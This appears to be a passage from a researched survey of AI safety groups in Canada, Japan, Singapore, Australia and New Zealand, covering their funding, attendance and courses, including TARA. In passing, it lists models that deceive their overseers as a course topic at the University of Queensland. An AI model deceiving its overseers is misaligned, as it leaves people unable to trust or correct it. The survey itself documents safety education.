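WAIA had failed to get support from two other sources. Laurier refused to register it as a club after it applied in July 2026, so it got no free rooms and no money from the students' union. Lucy and Josh had chosen not to register and regretted it. In August, Kairos turned WAIA down for the Pathfinder Fellowship. Cruz writes that the reason was limited mentor capacity and that the decision "was not about the strength of the group". A shortage of mentors may well have been the reason, since Kairos had plenty of money by then. But Kairos found mentors for other groups, so it must have ranked the applicants somehow. Cruz calls the Manifund application the group's only remaining funding option and doesn't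 mention Kairos's Support Grants, which come without a mentor and seem worth trying.

The money would pay for talks, a careers panel and an eight-week introductory course for 12 to 20 students, or two such courses at the higher amount. None of it would go to the organisers. The food budget is about $60 a session, or $3 to $5 per person, well below what UBC spent on the dinners that seemed to keep people coming.

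Cruz estimates that in a typical first course, 20 people apply, 15 are accepted and 6 finish. Two such courses would produce 12 graduates, which is also Cruz's figure for a realistic bad outcome. At $5,000, that is a little over $400 per graduate, events included, compared with $125 if 40 people finished. Nobody had offered any money by 31 August 2026, and it is unclear whether a donor came forward later.

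Applicants have reason to make their groups look good, so the application's admissions are more reliable than the achievements it claims. Cruz discloses both refusals, says that WAIA depends heavily on its founder, and concedes that it has never run a course lasting several weeks. Cruz also writes of founding the group and then "hiring" King Dixon as co-founder within two weeks of the launch, but on its website the Waterloo AI Association credits both of them with starting it after "a conversation between friends". The events planned in April, listed on its *Learn, discuss, connect* page, included a LinkedIn headshot session, so the five events may not all have been about AI safety.

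The location is the strongest part of the pitch. Cruz argues that the University of Waterloo sends more students into software and machine-learning jobs than any other Canadian university, often with placements at leading AI companies before graduating, and that no AI safety group reaches them. Cruz doesn't say how many of WAIA's 22 members study there.

The claim that Waterloo lacked a campus AI safety group seems roughly right. The lecturer Matthew Silk founded the Ethics of AI Society there in 2022 in a philosophy course. It has over a hundred members, but it deals more with ethics and governance than with catastrophic risk. EA Waterloo held two meetups on AI alignment with KWR, a local rationality group, at least one of them on campus.

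### Montreal and Victoria

Besides the early programme at Mila, Montreal has had a student club at McGill University, AI Alignment McGill. The club describes reading groups and hackathons, and its first project was a tool called AlignmentSearch. A sign-up form online in May 2024 offered a seven-week reading group using Richard Ngo's curriculum, with an hour of discussion each week. In November 2025, the club's page on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, listed no past or upcoming events. This is only weak evidence that the club had stopped, because student groups often announce events elsewhere.

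In the summer of 2023, a general AI club at the University of Victoria started a reading group on safety research. The group covered topics including interpretability and governance, and met at least 42 times. It has since stopped, but UVic AI invites anyone who wants it back to send an email (*AI Ethics Reading Group*).

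## Asia and Australia: reports to funders and campus club registers

In Tokyo, Singapore and Melbourne, the AI safety groups with the fullest public records are city groups rather than campus groups. One reason is probably that a city group that wants to pay someone has to report its achievements to funders, while a student club that only wants a room fills in a form for the students' union.

Some student groups in the region are hard for outsiders to find. In January 2026 NAIS, a group at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, invited students on Telegram to a weekly reading fellowship. The group planned 90-minute meetings on Thursday evenings, with free food, to work through the AI Safety Atlas, an online textbook.

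AI safety clubs at the University of Tokyo, the National University of Singapore and Monash University in Melbourne are harder to find and may not exist. The AISafety.com directory listed no campus groups in Japan or South Korea in March 2026, but it could easily miss a group that organises on Telegram.

### Tokyo

Blaine William Rogers, a machine-learning engineer, started AI Safety Tokyo in January 2023 after finding nobody else in Japan inclined to work on AI safety. Visa problems ruled out looking for grants, so Rogers paid for everything personally. It helped that Rogers spoke Japanese and could knock on people's doors and invite them to lunch.

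The group's main activity was a *benkyoukai*, or study group. It met 47 times in the first year, with 4 to 13 people at each meeting and seven on average. Fifty-two people came at least once, and 31 of them came back. Those who returned came about ten times each on average, so a fairly small core kept the group going. Some attendees worked at Google, Amazon or Rakuten, and others at universities and research institutes. Rogers also gave undergraduates at the Shibaura Institute of Technology a lecture on the mathematics of language models, which included some material on AI safety.

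The figures come from an offer on Manifund in which Rogers tried to sell an impact certificate for AI Safety Tokyo's first year. With an impact certificate, the founder does the work first, and a funder who likes the results pays for them afterwards. Rogers pointed out that Open Philanthropy seemed to pay some organisers of university groups $60,000 to $95,000 a year, and thought AI Safety Tokyo had done as well as the EA university groups Rogers knew. Rogers put the chance of a new group doing this well at 20%, but admitted making the number up. The offer page shows no bids.

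The most important claim for a buyer was that at least four mid-career academics and professionals had changed direction because of the group. Rogers called them "HEAs", the Centre for Effective Altruism's abbreviation for highly engaged effective altruists, and wrote of "actual career changes". They were at quite different stages, though. One was working closely with ALIGN, a new Japanese funding organisation. Another had taught a BlueDot governance course and was starting an organisation to share safety practices among AI companies. The third was looking for a job on a safety team at a large AI lab, and the fourth was still considering a move into research. Anyone selling a year's work will pick out its successes, so it would help to know what the last two did next.

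A later update from AI Safety Tokyo gives new attendance figures but doesn't mention the four again. In the second year and the start of the third, 54 new people came, and 16 of them came more than once. This return rate of 30% is half the first year's. The group had gone from weekly to monthly meetings by then, so newcomers had fewer chances to come back, which may explain some of the drop.

The update also reports an average of seven people per seminar and 13 regulars, meaning people who had been to two of the last three. Thirteen regulars would account for at least 26 attendances over those three seminars, or almost nine per seminar, which is more than the reported average. Perhaps the last three were unusually full.

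Rogers moved back to the UK in late 2024. The group describes a "soft change in leadership" but doesn't name a successor, and it isn't clear who runs it as of late 2026. Rogers stayed involved, and in April 2025 hosted the second TAIS with Kaitlan Melone, a one-day technical safety conference in Tokyo with 203 people on its list. The group's website lists both hosts as staff of Noeon Research, the Tokyo company that organised the conference with the group.

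AI Safety Tokyo's study group page, *勉強会しませんか* (roughly, "Won't you join our study group?"), describes monthly meetings in English and refers people to ALIGN if they would prefer Japanese. The topics listed there run into 2025 and include Japan's AI Promotion Act and *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superintelligence. On the EA Forum, the group still advertises weekly meetings and dates its activities from 2022, but its own page is the better guide to how often it meets.

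Few of AI Safety Tokyo's members are students. Its *自己紹介* ("self-introduction") lists 29 members and guests, of whom two are students and two are professors at the University of Tokyo. Most of the others are engineers, researchers or company founders. The list also includes the founder of Effective Altruism Japan, which works with the group. Another member, Masayuki Nagai of EA Japan, has run an online alignment study group in Japanese.

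AI Safety Tokyo thinks it may be the only local group that mainly reaches people in mid-career. These people have more skills than students but worry more about job security, and there are few safety jobs in Japan. The Dutch student groups had much the same difficulty. AI Safety Tokyo has appealed for professors at Japanese universities to supervise doctoral students on safety topics. It would also like to pay a full-time organiser, a role Kairos is considering for its "key regions". The group says Open Philanthropy named it as an example of work worth funding but never gave it any money.

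### Singapore

Miro Plueckebaum founded the Singapore AI Safety Hub, which opened in early 2025 as a co-working, events and community space. He had been a product lead at ByteDance and was also working for an AI governance programme at Oxford at the time, according to SCAI's *Miro Plueckebaum* (2025), a participant profile from a Singapore government conference. The hub's launch party had 112 people on its list. A joint event, BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Meet-Up Singapore*, had 91 on its list and was open to people who knew nothing about AI safety.

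In 2025 the hub advertised for an executive director to run a residency programme and raise money, at 120,000 to 150,000 Singapore dollars a year (Singapore AI Safety Hub, *Executive Director*, 2025). In December 2025 it began changing from a local community group into an international research organisation. By September 2026 it had grown from the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff to 10 and expected to reach 20 within months (Singapore AI Safety Hub, *Head of Operations*, 2026). Plueckebaum was then managing director, working mainly from London, and Vivian Leung directed the programmes from Singapore.

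Most of the achievements in that advertisement have little to do with student life. They include safety tests of a leading Chinese model and joint research with the governments of South Korea and Singapore. The hub also reports up to 6,000 applicants for a single round of its programmes, but doesn't give the number of places.

One of the programmes is a new research fellowship, described in the Singapore AI Safety Hub's *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship*. It offered fellows 5,000 Singapore dollars a month, housing, travel and up to US$30,000 of computing power per project. They would also get weekly advice from a mentor at the National University of Singapore, Oxford, Tsinghua or Fudan, among others. Most campus groups can't provide this kind of supervised research. But the first round was residential and ran from 21 September to 4 December 2026, so undergraduates with lectures would find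 it difficult to take part.

Spectra, a community initiative affiliated with the hub, is much easier for a student to join. Its session *AI Safety - Back To Basics* ran for an hour and a half from 6:30 in the evening and required no reading beforehand. Participants spent half an hour reading the Singapore Consensus, a document on priorities for safety research, and 15 minutes discussing it. They then voted on a second text, which they read and discussed more quickly. A later session, *AI Safety - Frustrations at the Frontier*, covered recent documents from Anthropic. Spectra doesn't say clearly who leads it.

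### Melbourne and Queensland

The University of Melbourne has a club called Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development (RAID). In the students' union's register, RAID promises to teach students to develop responsible AI tools, put them in teams for practical projects and prepare them for competitions. It also wants to debate the responsible use of AI. None of its six aims mentions catastrophic risk or loss of control, so it only partly overlaps with AI safety groups.

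The EA Forum nevertheless has a page for RAID among its university groups, with 11 past events, including coffee meetings in the second semester of 2023. Neither page names a founder or a current officer. The register entry lists a mailbox number and proves that the club existed, but such an entry can stay online long after a club's last meeting.

QuASI (the Queensland AI Safety Initiative) is a student-led AI safety group at the University of Queensland. Its *Reading Fellowships* describes an eight-week technical course on preventing catastrophic risks, with topics such as models that deceive the people overseeing them. The weekly sessions follow almost the same format as UBC AI Safety's, including silent reading and a free dinner, so the two groups may have taken it from the same source. QuASI also offers a policy course.

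QuASI doesn't name its founder or leaders on these pages or give any numbers for its courses. The course description is still better evidence of activity than a register entry, because it gives a meeting format, a curriculum and an application deadline of 9 March, though not the year.

Students in Melbourne can also go to the city group, AI Safety Melbourne, which has held dinners, talks and hackathons and written submissions to government. The EA Forum lists 16 past events for the group but no leaders. It seems to have started as a chapter of AI Safety Australia and New Zealand, whose founders launched chapters in Melbourne and Brisbane.

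### Australia and New Zealand

Those founders, Chris Leong and Yanni Kyriacos, ran AI Safety Australia and New Zealand in their spare time from 2022 to April 2024, usually for less than ten hours a week between them. They tried more than 15 kinds of event and taught at least three introductory courses. In May 2024 Kyriacos went full-time with a year's funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker with roots in effective altruism, and Leong moved on to other things. An undated page on the AI Alignment Forum lists Leong as the organiser, so such listings are not a reliable guide to current leaders.

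Kyriacos organised monthly meetups in Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra, Brisbane, Auckland and Wellington. According to Kyriacos's *Year 2 Funding Proposal*, these attracted more than 350 different people in nine months and cost $3,600, or about $10 a person. Kyriacos prefers to count "connections" between people, which cost $6 or less each, but some of these are guesses, so the head counts are more useful to a donor. For a careers conference with at least 55 people, the proposal suggests more than 100 unique connections, assuming that each person met at least three others. If 55 people each met three others, that would make only about 83 pairs.

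In 2025 Kyriacos asked donors on Manifund for $121,070 to keep AI Safety Australia and New Zealand's only full-time post for another 12 months. The salary made up $96,000, and the rest was for marketing and events. If the money did not arrive within two months, the organisation would have to go back to relying on volunteers.

Manifund's donors don't seem to have paid the $121,070. The record for Yanni Kyriacos there shows $14,901 for a technical course and $5,167 for the Sydney AI Safety Hub, but nothing towards that sum. By 2026 AI Safety ANZ had a new director, Michael Kerrison, and Coefficient Giving was paying for salaries and overheads. In a later funding application, the organisation describes this support as "over 100K for 1.5 years", without giving the currency. It isn't clear whether the organisation went without a paid director, or for how long.

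That application asked for $5,000 in travel grants for New Zealand's first AI safety conference. Emma Humphrey, who leads the New Zealand work part-time, had built a Christchurch group from nothing to more than 350 members in six months, through over 25 events. The application describes these members as active but gives no figure for typical attendance. AI Safety ANZ was going to hold the conference with or without the grant, and the travel money would bring people from other cities, including master's and doctoral students whose universities wouldn't pay for the trip. The conference's organisers were BlueDot graduates and members of the EA community, although AI Safety ANZ's *AI Safety New Zealand Conference 2026* advertised it mainly to professionals and specialists.

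Kyriacos opened the Sydney AI Safety Hub, a co-working space, in March 2025. In 2026, a Sydney AI Safety Space, which may be the same project under a new name, was offering free desks in the suburb of Chippendale. Twenty-six people signed up for the Space's *Sydney Watch Party* to watch an AI Safety ANZ panel about a parliamentary inquiry into AI. Participants could also start writing their own submissions to the inquiry, which were due by 14 September 2026.

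Sydney also has a summer programme, the Sydney AI Safety Fellowship. In 2026 it ran for ten weeks, seven of them in person between 10 January and 1 March. Those dates fall largely within the Australian universities' summer break, so a student could take part without missing much of a semester. An earlier *Sydney AI Safety Fellowship*, held at the same time of year, gave people from Australia and New Zealand a desk, talks and time for their own projects.

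### A course on Saturdays

The best documented programme from AI Safety Australia and New Zealand is the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), a training course that first ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline*, by Nelson Gardner-Challis and Ruben Castaing, reports that 46 people applied for 21 places and 19 finished. They included software engineers, academics and students up to master's level.

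TARA ran every Saturday from 9:30 to 5:00 for 14 weeks, and participants studied for another three hours and 25 minutes in a typical week before the projects began. The teacher of the UBC course wanted to try a similar format next. TARA got through much more of the ARENA curriculum than the UBC course had, covering the foundations, the inner workings of language models and ways of testing them. It left out reinforcement learning and kept the last three weeks for projects. Covering the whole curriculum at that pace would have taken 25 weeks.

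To encourage people to stay, the organisers had each participant pay a bond of 150 Australian dollars and returned 165 to those who attended at least ten sessions and completed a project. The bond may have helped retention, but accepting fewer than half the applicants would have helped too. On average, those who finished thought they would have had a 42% chance of completing the curriculum alone.

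The course cost 18,880 Australian dollars, or about 900 per participant, and Ryan Kidd paid for it. The cost was low partly because volunteers did much of the work and the rooms were free. EA Melbourne put the organisers in touch with the company that lent them its Melbourne office. The organisers expected later rounds to cost more because they would have to pay for some of the work volunteers had done.

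At the end, 15 of the 19 felt more motivated to work in AI safety and one felt less motivated, mainly because the material was so hard. Three had found part-time safety roles through their projects, and one had a place on a research programme. A year later, TARA (2026) reported that 60% of the 2025 graduates it surveyed, or nine of 15, had found a fellowship or a safety job. If the other four of the 19 finishers found nothing, the share is 47%. Kyriacos's target was for more than half to move into safety roles within a year, so whether TARA met it depends on those four people and on whether a fellowship counts as a role.

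Either figure is good for a part-time course, but some participants already had relevant experience. Broeren, now TARA's technical programme manager, was president and education director of the EA group at the University of Melbourne between 2022 and 2024. Broeren took the course in 2025 and got into SPAR the same year. It is hard to say how much TARA contributed to Broeren's getting into SPAR and how much the years in a student group did.

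TARA has since spread from Australia into Asia. Its first round of 2026 again ran over 14 Saturdays and took about 75 people in six cities. For the second round, it was considering 12 cities, including Tokyo, Singapore, Taipei, Hong Kong, Bangalore, Delhi and Hyderabad, and would choose among them based on the number and quality of applicants. It was also hiring teachers at 80 Australian dollars an hour to lead the Saturday sessions remotely.
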